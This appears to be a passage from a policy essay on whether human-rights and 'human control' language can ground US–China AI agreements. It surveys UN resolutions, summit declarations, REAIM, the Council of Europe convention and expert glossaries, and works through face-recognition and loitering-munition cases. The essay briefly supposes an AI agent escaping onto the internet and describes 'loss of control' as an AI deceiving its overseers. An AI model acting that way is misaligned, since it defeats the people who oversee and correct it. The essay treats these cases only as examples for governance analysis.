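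In his first term, President Trump's officials preferred to speak of "American values", but in his second they speak mostly of winning. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race", and its epigraph, by Trump, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *AI's Great Power Paradox*). In the plan, the administration complains that international bodies promote codes of conduct at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies try to shape standards for face recognition. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, observes that "American AI" now means AI that runs on American chips and models. Under Biden it meant AI from countries that accepted certain commitments.

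In one respect this makes a deal with Beijing easier, since China no longer has to pass a test of values that it was bound to fail. But it also leaves less moral language to base a deal on. In November 2025 the United States stayed away from the UN's review of its human rights record, which every member state regularly undergoes. That comes close to refusing to let others hold it to its own words on human rights. The administration has not renounced human rights, and a later one may use Biden's phrases again, but a rival would be unwise to rely on language that changes with American elections.

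### Is culture a reason or an excuse?

In the spring of 1993, before a UN conference on human rights in Vienna, Asian governments including China's adopted the Bangkok Declaration. They accepted that human rights are universal, but added that states must bear in mind national and regional particularities and differences of history, culture and religion. They also stressed sovereignty and objected to donors making aid conditional on human rights. According to Xiaorong Li's *“Asian Values” and the Universality of Human Rights*, some officials in prosperous East and Southeast Asian countries went further, claiming that Asia had its own values and that this justified judging their governments differently.

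The Indian economist Amartya Sen answered the advocates of Asian values in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). He pointed out that Asia holds more than half of the world's people and that no single set of values unites them. Its traditions include defenders of tolerance, such as the Indian emperors Ashoka and Akbar. Even Confucius, whom the advocates liked to cite, advised telling a ruler the truth when it would offend him. Western traditions include many authoritarians, among them Plato. Sen also denied that development requires repression. He argued that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. China, by contrast, lost close to 30 million people in the famine of 1958–61, when no newspaper or opposition party could challenge the policies that caused it.

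Sen's history refutes the claim that freedom is foreign to Asia, but not a narrower claim about priorities. Ashoka's subjects enjoyed toleration because he chose to grant it, not because they had a right to it. And a government could accept everything Sen wrote and still rank public order above privacy today. An essay published by the Carnegie Council (1996) suggests that, beyond a core of agreed rights, cultures differ more about which rights come first than about what the rights are. The core includes freedom from slavery, genocide and arbitrary killing, and governments accused of violating these rights usually deny the facts and seldom defend themselves on cultural grounds.

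The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, describes how officials can use culture as an excuse to ignore ethical demands about AI. They can say that the local culture lacks the relevant value, such as a concern for privacy, or that it has a competing one, such as support for state intervention. Advocates of human rights hope to rule out both excuses with a universal standard that courts can enforce. Wong sympathizes, but thinks these advocates have neglected culture themselves. In his view, a theory of universal rights is incomplete if it cannot explain what role, if any, culture should play in applying them, and the approach may fail where people regard it as foreign.

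That leaves open who speaks for the culture. Coeckelbergh (2025) accepts Wong's point, noting that societies that emphasize community may not see individual rights as important. He recommends cross-cultural dialogue open to everyone affected, but doubts it can happen while nationalist governments treat each other as enemies. In negotiations between rival states, the foreign ministry usually speaks for a culture. Negotiators who adjust a right to suit Chinese culture will in practice be adjusting it to suit the Chinese government, which is the abuse Wong set out to prevent.

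Hine is more hopeful, arguing in *Governing Silicon Valley and Shenzhen* (2024) that a values-pluralistic human rights framework can accommodate both the American and the Chinese systems of AI governance. Pluralism means that a shared value can have more than one legitimate interpretation. Privacy is a good candidate, since Chinese ideas of privacy leave the government more room to use personal data than Western ones do. If both interpretations are legitimate, two quite different data laws could each count as protecting privacy.

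The philosopher Risse writes that the Chinese system's rules are in constant tension with human rights and may be fundamentally incompatible with them. Hine supports pluralism, but in her essay on China's AI ethics she warns that Beijing's calls for it could amount to a demand that others tolerate abuses, and she considers human rights abuse a reasonable red line for Washington. The Chinese and American governments would have to agree on where to draw that line, however, and they disagree most about the practices that Hine would put beyond it.

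### Face recognition in a railway station

Suppose the police in a large city connect the cameras in its main station to face recognition software. The software compares every passenger with a watch list and alerts an officer when it finds a match. Any assessment of the system has to consider the passengers' privacy, public security and non-discrimination.

Chinese and Western governments recognize all of these rights. China's 2021 data protection law permits identification cameras in public places only where public security requires them, and makes operators put up signs. China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposes discrimination by ethnicity, belief or gender in the design of algorithms. The European Union's AI Act bans most live face recognition by police in public, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person or stopping a terrorist attack. The United States has no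 general federal law on face recognition, although some states and cities have their own laws.

Suppose the police enter twenty names into a facial recognition system, all of them murder suspects or kidnapped children, and the system deletes every other face within seconds. This clearly improves security with little loss of privacy. The Chinese and American governments could both approve of it, and so could the EU if a judge had authorized it.

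**Biased software.** The station has 100,000 passengers a day, of whom 10,000 belong to an ethnic minority. The software wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 of the majority but 1 in 1,000 of the minority. That produces 9 false alarms a day among the majority and 10 among the minority, so a tenth of the passengers get more than half of the false alarms. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST found that false matches were often ten to a hundred times more common for some groups than for others, although several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces. All three governments could call this discrimination and order better software without giving up anything they wanted.

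**A long list.** The new software is equally accurate for everyone. The interior ministry then adds to the list everyone who organized a protest in the past year and every member of the minority with relatives abroad. Under human rights law, a limit on privacy must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Most people on the list are not suspected of any crime. Organizing a peaceful protest is itself a right, and singling people out by ethnicity is discrimination even if the software rarely errs. The police are therefore violating human rights.

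The same facts support a different verdict in China's official vocabulary, in which security protects human rights, so a system that prevents unrest protects the rights of all the other passengers to live and travel safely. The ministry would say that it selected people for the risk they posed, not for their ethnicity, and that foreign critics should respect China's sovereignty. It could even cite the Universal Declaration, which protects privacy in Article 12 but allows limits on rights in Article 29 for the sake of public order and the general welfare. Its opponents would reply that Article 29 allows only the limits those aims require "in a democratic society", and the two sides would then argue about what "democratic" means.

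The long list resembles events in Xinjiang, in western China, where the authorities have used AI to track and detain Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Hine reports that Beijing defends this by calling the region a risk to national security. Because that argument is about security rather than culture, neither Sen's reply nor Wong's warning fully addresses it.

This result counts against premise 2, because the shared vocabulary worked for cases that were easy to settle anyway but failed on the kind of case that makes people want rules on face recognition.

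The split is not simply between China and the West, either. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it dangerous to treat technology as a battle between democracy and authoritarianism, because that framing puts rights at risk everywhere. American immigration officers have been expanding their use of face recognition, and Werbach suggests that the United States may now be closer to China on such matters than to most other Western democracies. The two governments might cooperate in resisting limits on how states use the technology. Rivals can therefore agree because both want to keep using face recognition, and such an agreement would be stable without depending on respect for human rights.

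### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One binding treaty applies human rights to AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also document systems that could significantly affect people's rights, give those people a way to complain, assess risks repeatedly, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban.

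These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each state may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". States have chosen differently, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway declared it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, and the European Union said it would do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures.

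The convention does not cover national defense. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. In the railway station, the rules may therefore depend on who runs the cameras. If the city police run them to catch thieves, a passenger should be able to find out about the system and challenge it. But the state need not follow the convention's procedures if an intelligence service runs the same cameras to look for spies, and the passenger then has only whatever protection other treaties and national law provide.

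Albania's signature brought the convention to 21 signatories by June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States signed under Biden in September 2024, on the first day, but has not ratified. Neither China nor Russia has signed, and the Council expelled Russia in 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Only the European Union has ratified, in May 2026. The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, followed by a three-month waiting period.

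So far, human rights language has led only one of the three rivals to sign a convention, and that convention does not cover the military and lets states exempt their intelligence agencies. China cannot sign now because it took no part in the negotiations. It can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every party agrees to invite it.

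## What rival powers have and have not signed

The Council of Europe's convention is unusual because it is legally binding. Most international texts on AI since 2023 are declarations or UN resolutions without legal force, so a government risks little by joining one. They are still relevant to premise 1, because a government that signs a declaration or sponsors a UN resolution publicly accepts its wording.

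The table compares five of these texts. The word counts exclude each text's own title. For "human rights", the number in brackets also excludes names such as "Universal Declaration of Human Rights".

| Text | Led by | Which of the three joined | "human rights" | "dignity" | "development" | "sovereignty" | "safe" or "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | United States, China | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
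| UN resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States | United States and China as sponsors; Russia let it pass | 14 (7) | 0 | 48 | 0 | 21 |
| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | All three as sponsors | 5 (3) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | France and India | China | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| A Coruña "Pathways to Action", February 2026 | Spain | None | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The two columns of zeros are surprising because Chinese and Western AI guidelines both use the word "dignity", and sovereignty is a regular theme in China's own AI initiatives. Yet Chinese diplomats left sovereignty out of the resolution they drafted. The agreements express the idea in milder wording. At Bletchley, governments agreed that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and both UN resolutions contain similar phrases. A state that promises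 in these texts to protect human rights therefore still decides how to do so.

Counting words also hides changes in their meaning. In the UN resolutions, "development" mostly means sustainable development, including the economic progress of poorer countries. In the A Coruña text, which is about military AI, four of the five uses of the word refer to building AI systems.

### The paired UN resolutions

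The United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It covers only non-military AI. Member states declare that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life of an AI system. They also call on one another to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and name arbitrary interference with privacy among the dangers of misuse.

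The American delegate who introduced the draft resolution on AI said her country had worked with more than 120 others on the wording, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The General Assembly's list of sponsors includes China but not Russia. However, Russia did not ask for a vote, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without one.

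Three months later China led a resolution of its own, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which deals mainly with helping developing countries acquire AI. The United States, Russia and Ukraine all co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, as it had the earlier resolution.

All three governments therefore accept the term "human rights" for civilian AI, by the standard set for premise 1. China accepted it in the stronger of the two texts. A critic of China's surveillance in Xinjiang can now quote a demand that China sponsored.

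The wording of the Chinese resolution suggests some reluctance, though, because it leaves out language that China had accepted in the American one. Its drafters copied most of the American description of trustworthy AI, including full respect for human rights, but dropped the words "privacy preserving" and didn't mention privacy anywhere else. They also left out the call to stop using systems that break human rights law. A more innocent explanation is that the Chinese resolution has a narrower subject and reaffirms the American one by name, so the drafters didn't need to repeat it all.

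China has also used the resolutions' shared wording against the United States. Both texts call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". On the day the Assembly adopted the second one, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its help and then criticized a proposed Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI and chips. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, he said such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. The Treasury issued the final rule that October. This is weak evidence about moral language, because the phrase is about trade rather than rights, but the United States did not treat its own words as a reason to hold back once it saw national security at stake.

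### The general AI summits

The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at the first AI summit, in November 2023. It lists 28 countries, including the United States and China but not Russia, along with the European Union. The declaration mentions human rights three times, but its main subject is safety. The governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or through loss of human control.

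That agreement did not last long. China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the company pledges there (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, 2025).

The two powers reversed positions at the AI Action Summit in Paris the following February. China signed the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), while the United States and Britain declined (DW, 2025).

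The moral wording probably doesn't explain Washington's refusal to sign the Paris statement. The statement refers to human rights as many times as the Bletchley Declaration, which Washington had signed. It also contains no more than Bletchley about safety, which Vice President Vance had mocked as "hand-wringing". Andrea Miotti, a campaigner against the development of superintelligent AI, complained that the draft had nothing about the security risks of such systems, according to Transformer's *Leaked* (2025). The statement did add aims that an administration opposed to regulation had more reason to dislike, such as limiting market concentration, making AI environmentally sustainable and coordinating its governance internationally.

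The UN has since started its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, including human rights, particularly the protection of children from harm by AI (UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). But the summary is the co-chairs' account of what they heard, and governments do not sign it, so it cannot show that the United States, China or Russia accepts its wording.

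### How the military summits lost both powers

The REAIM summits on military AI, started by the Netherlands and South Korea, are a better guide to arms agreements than the UN resolutions and the Paris statement, which explicitly exclude military AI. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, reports that more than 50 countries endorsed the "Call to Action" from the first summit (The Hague, 2023) and more than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from the second (Seoul, 2024).

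RSIS reports that the United States and China both endorsed the first document, but only the United States endorsed the second. According to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), China endorsed neither. RSIS is probably right, because it discusses each summit separately, while the Reuters story covers both in a single sentence.

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries there, 35 endorsed the "Pathways to Action" at the summit. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, most of them European. Russia did not endorse the document, and it was the first from REAIM that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

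Delegates and analysts gave several reasons:

- **Relations between allies.** Attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. RSIS mentions the possible American annexation of Greenland, the war in Ukraine and disputes over regulating technology companies.
- **Delay.** The summit should have taken place in 2025, and RSIS thinks governments lost momentum while they waited.
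- **Fear of falling behind.** The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to be bound by them when their adversaries are not.
- **More concrete commitments.** Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing policies more specific than those in the earlier documents.

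The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolutions behind a parallel process in the General Assembly, and meant them to bring REAIM's ideas to more states. RSIS therefore rejects another suggestion from some observers, that governments had moved on from REAIM to that process.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarizes a different account by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily. Jin argued that Washington wants to keep its technological lead and prefers to write rules with its allies. He wrote that Beijing found principles such as "responsible use" too vague, suspected ideological bias in some provisions, and feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance while China was still catching up. Because Beijing Daily is a newspaper of the city's Communist Party, his account is better evidence of how China wants others to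 see its refusal than of why it refused.

Jin's and Afina's claims about vagueness cannot both be true of the same governments, and the text of REAIM's document supports Afina's. It asks states to keep audit trails, review new weapons for legality, train operators before they use a system, name a responsible national official and consider channels for crisis communication. The language is soft, and states need to share information only "where consistent with national security". But a rival could still check whether a government had appointed an official, though not whether it was being "responsible".

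The A Coruña document left out the most demanding proposal, a binding agreement to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control, which a commission of experts attached to REAIM had recommended. RSIS considers the omission unsurprising because no nuclear-armed state voted for a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear risks. Britain, France and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, endorsed the document without the proposal, but the United States and China still did not.

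China's delegate in A Coruña, Li Chijiang, nevertheless used stronger moral language than the document he declined to sign. He called for a "people-centered" approach, compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), and weapons that always remain under human control. Under the document's weaker standard, AI should support human judgment and not replace it, and the degree of human involvement depends on the circumstances. Beijing will therefore use the moral vocabulary in a speech without accepting a list of practical steps alongside it, and its absence from the signatories does not show that it rejects that vocabulary.

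### Common ground in the two countries' own documents

Governments may choose their words for foreign audiences, which is one reason to look at what they write for people at home. Siddiqui and colleagues did this for the United States and China. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, and papers from AI companies. They excluded international declarations.

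Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and extracted 430 passages. They labeled each passage by the risk or governance method it discussed, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents at Georgetown University. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled any differences between their ratings by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material matched, "moderate" if there was some agreement but important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

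| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Fragile systems; bias; unexplained decisions; dangerous capabilities; poor cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; testing by simulated attack |
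| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

Privacy was the only one of the eight risks with weak overlap. It is also the clearest case of a human right on the list, and the one that China's UN resolution omits. Agreement was strongest on reliability and transparency, which a government can want for purely practical reasons. For example, the police at the railway station would want reliable software whoever is on their watch list.

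The moderate category contains some real differences. Officials and companies in both the United States and China worry that AI could help someone make chemical weapons. President Biden's executive order on AI called for tests of how much a model adds to what people could already find out. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Both sides agree that a model should not explain how to make nerve gas, but a model that passed the Chinese test might not pass an American one.

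The study has limits as evidence for premise 1. It had no category for dignity or for human rights in general. The researchers labeled passages using their own judgment and calculated no formal measure of consistency. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. The researchers were also looking for topics that diplomats could usefully discuss. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) explain in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, an earlier version of the work, that they set aside subjects that were too sensitive or tied to existing tensions. Most moral disputes between the two governments fit that description.

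### Does thinner moral wording win more signatures?

Of the five texts in the table, the one with the most about human rights is a resolution that Washington and Beijing both sponsored. Neither government endorsed the A Coruña document, which mentions human rights once. This is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if rivals could agree only on thin moral language. Five texts of different lengths cannot establish a trend, but they count against the idea that removing moral words is enough to get rivals to join.

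The idea could still be right about the stage before signing, when negotiators remove divisive words. None of the five texts appeals to democratic values, a favorite phrase of the Biden administration, or uses China's term "sovereignty". The definition of autonomous weapons that all three governments let through in September 2026 no longer mentioned ethical considerations. "Human rights" may survive this process because each government can read its own priorities into it.

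A text's sponsor seems to matter less than one might expect. Within four months in 2024, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution, which looks like an exchange of favors. Russia, however, co-sponsored only the Chinese text. That text contains less about human rights, so Russia's choice could reflect either the sponsor or the wording.

The forum explains part of Russia's record. In the General Assembly, a government can let a resolution pass by staying silent, but to join a summit declaration it must attend and sign. China says it prefers the UN, as Li repeated in A Coruña. But China also signed at Bletchley and Paris, so the forum cannot determine its choices.

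The change of government in Washington is the explanation that best fits the American record. The United States joined the Bletchley Declaration, both UN resolutions and the first two REAIM documents under Biden, then refused the Paris statement and the A Coruña document under Trump. The references to human rights barely changed between Bletchley and Paris, so the administration's attitude to regulation and to its allies probably explains the difference. The Trump administration does not refuse every shared text, since it accepted the September definition.

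That explanation does not work for China, which had the same leader throughout. China endorsed a general call for responsible military AI in 2023 but did not endorse the later documents, which were more specific. Its choices on civilian AI are harder to explain, because it signed at Bletchley and in Paris but not in Seoul.

Both governments therefore seem to have accepted moral wording more readily than practical commitments, especially military ones. This supports premise 1, because the rivals do accept some of the same terms. But the texts provide little evidence about whether those terms would make a government keep an arms agreement, because the signatories to most of the texts gave up nothing they wanted to keep.

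## Human control: one phrase, several meanings

American and Chinese leaders have used the phrase "human control", or words close to it, at three meetings since 2024. In 2024 it referred to control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in September 2026 to control over the development of AI in general, and that November to control over military operations. The phrase is therefore a good test of premise 2, which requires rivals to apply a shared term in the same way.

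### The Lima sentence and the UN votes

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House reported that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official account included the same point. The two leaders asked only for prudence in other military uses of AI.

The Lima sentence rules out a machine that launches nuclear missiles on its own, which few leaders would want. It leaves open how much AI may do before the decision reaches a person. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false and told his superiors. If software had done Petrov's job and confirmed the attack, Soviet leaders would still have controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they would have had only minutes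 to make it, based on a false report.

The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025, when it demanded "human control and oversight" over the "command, control and communications systems" of nuclear weapons, a category that usually includes early warning. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) says that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which was not among the nine, must have abstained. The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the same text by 115 votes to 8 in November, according to the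 Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The United States probably wasn't voting to let machines decide, even though its vote looks like a retreat from the Lima sentence. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had jointly promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise would cover Petrov's job too, yet all three voted against the resolution. They may have objected less to the principle than to being told how to run their arsenals by the Assembly, where states without nuclear weapons have a large majority.

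Even so, the votes matter for premise 1, which requires governments to let others quote their words back to them. The United States has used "human control" about nuclear weapons, but it opposed a text that would have made the phrase easier to quote against it. On the same day, the Assembly also voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal talks in Geneva on military AI in general. The United States and Russia opposed that too, while China neither opposed it nor abstained.

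### Two accounts of the September summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026. Before the talks, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. At the White House, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to ensure that the development of AI "is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

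Xi also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Trump seems to have taken this as a request to slow down and share technology. After the visit he told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress" and that a country in the lead does not "open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Within days, he had said both that Beijing wanted to leave AI alone and that it wanted to stop American progress.

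The two governments published separate accounts of their agreement, which on AI are almost the same apart from the name of the technology. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American expression and would look for common ground, according to CRI's *외교부 대변인, 인공지능 문제 관련 기자 질문에 답변* (2026), a Korean-language report from Chinese state media.

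Xi had used the phrase "human control" in public, but neither government's description of the dialogue mentions it, and it is not among China's eight outcomes. He also used it more broadly than the leaders had in Lima. If all AI development must stay under human control, a company breaks the rule when one of its agents escapes onto the internet, even if no weapon is involved. But Xi did not explain who must keep control, over which systems, or whether an army that lets a missile select its own target has lost control.

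### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their understanding on military AI to the broadcaster CNBC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of it from that interview:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
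- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

An army that started an offensive on a general's order and left every later strike to software would satisfy the last version but break the first. Bessent also spoke of humans being "involved", which is weaker than control, because an officer who watches a screen while a machine picks targets is involved in some sense. The first version assumes that the machine makes the decisions.

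No written statement establishes which version the leaders meant. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the Chinese account, taken from Xinhua, in which Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He had used the same phrase in September, and it refers to AI in general. Washington had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported on the talks. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but gave no details.

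On the day they met, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a written joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima sentence and add Russia's agreement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) lists UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials in international courts among the declaration's contents, but not AI. Putin said afterwards that the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

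### Why there are two glossaries

The clearest evidence of what each side means by human control comes from unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on military AI, which the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019. The experts decided to write parallel glossaries, one by each team, so that each side would know precisely what the other meant. The American team published its first version in August 2024 and has added ten terms since.

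For a joint glossary, the two teams would have had to agree on every definition, and the easiest way to agree on a difficult term is to define it loosely. Because each team wrote its own glossary, neither had to compromise, and readers can easily see where the definitions differ.

Both define "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and scholars often use about autonomous weapons. The American entry, in the Brookings Institution's glossary (2024), comes from a primer by the defense analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre and has three parts. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must be properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained, so that they can control it effectively.

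The Chinese experts note in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) that the phrase is not an official military term. They understand it to mean that humans must confirm the weapon's actions at critical points, "such as target verification, targeting, and before executing a strike", and that the weapon must not rely entirely on its sensors or software there.

Under the American definition, people can exercise most of their control before launch, through what they know and how well they have prepared, whereas the Chinese definition requires them to exercise it during the attack. Neither definition is government policy. The American team says that none of its definitions are official, and the Chinese team calls its definition of human control "our understanding".

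The Chinese experts use Xi's phrase in their entry on trustworthy AI, where they write that AI should stay "always under human control" and also discuss privacy and human wellbeing. The American glossary has a separate entry for "loss of control", which means that people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them. This differs from the problem of a weapon that picks its own targets, because a missile might do exactly what its designers intended and still hit something that no person had identified as a target.

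### Twenty munitions looking for radars

A commander wants to destroy an enemy's air defenses. She sends 20 small flying munitions to an area of 10 by 10 kilometers, where they will circle for up to two hours. Each one searches for radar signals that match a stored list, dives at the first match and explodes. Her operators can recall any munition that has not yet begun its dive, but they do not see which radar it has chosen.

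The weapon is realistic. Israel's Harpy, which also circles and dives at radars, has existed for decades, and China bought some in the 1990s.

**The American glossary.** The commander chose the area, the time limit and the type of target, so she made an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon. If the manufacturer tested it properly and the operators are trained, only the requirement of sufficient information is in doubt. In a desert that contains only an air defense battery, she probably knows enough. If the area includes a civilian airport, she may not, unless she is sure that the munitions can tell its radar from a military one. Her information could also go out of date, for example if an enemy crew drove a mobile radar up to a hospital an hour after launch. The weapon may therefore meet the American definition, depending on where and for how long she uses it.

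The weapon fails the Chinese glossary's definition wherever the commander sends it, because no person verifies any particular radar, selects it or confirms the strike. The operators can recall a munition, but not recalling it doesn't amount to confirming its target. To comply, her operators might have to make three confirmations for each of 20 munitions. That would mean 60 confirmations in two hours, or one every two minutes, over radio links that the enemy would be trying to jam.

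But the American definition is sometimes stricter than the Chinese one. The officer in Belmark, one of the two imaginary states, approved a computer's list of forty people in ten seconds. If he pressed a button at each of the three points, he could argue that a human had confirmed every step. The Chinese experts might answer that he was relying entirely on the software, but their entry doesn't specify how much he has to know. He clearly fails the American test, because his decisions were not informed.

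### What government policy would allow

The two governments' own policies differ from the glossaries. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Under the January 2023 version, designers must make sure that the people using a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. American officials told the UN expert group in 2018 that the appropriate level depends on the situation, and that judgment about the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. This preference for "judgment" is probably one reason the group's drafts refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

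The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. The radar munitions, with their fixed area and two-hour limit, could meet that requirement. Senior officials would normally have to review such a weapon before the military developed it and again before it entered service, and each attack would still have to comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). But the directive does not require anyone to approve each radar as a target.

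In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, which the Tsinghua glossary summarizes, China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five characteristics, and the commander's munitions have only one of them.

| Characteristic | What it means | Do the munitions have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough to kill | Yes, they could kill a radar's crew |
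| Full autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole mission | No, because operators can recall them |
| Irreversibility | No way to stop the weapon once activated | No, for the same reason |
| Indiscriminate killing | It attacks regardless of conditions, situations and targets | No, they attack only listed radars |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its functions beyond what humans predicted | No, their software does not change |

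China's proposed ban applies only to a weapon that has all five characteristics, so it would not cover this one, even though it fails the Chinese experts' definition of human control. The munitions escape the ban most obviously because the commander can recall them. Even if the commander could not, they would have only the first three characteristics, because they would not attack indiscriminately or learn. China could therefore accept the ban and keep its Harpies. Few generals would want a weapon that the ban does cover, since it would attack anything, could not be stopped and would change in ways they could not predict.

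It is less clear whether the munitions belong in the acceptable category. Weapons in that category must "always remain under human control" and allow people to intervene at any time. If control means being able to stop the weapon, the munitions qualify while the radio link works. If it means confirming each target, they don't qualify, and they fall into neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable category. The glossary quotes the government's categories and gives its own definition of control without reconciling the two.

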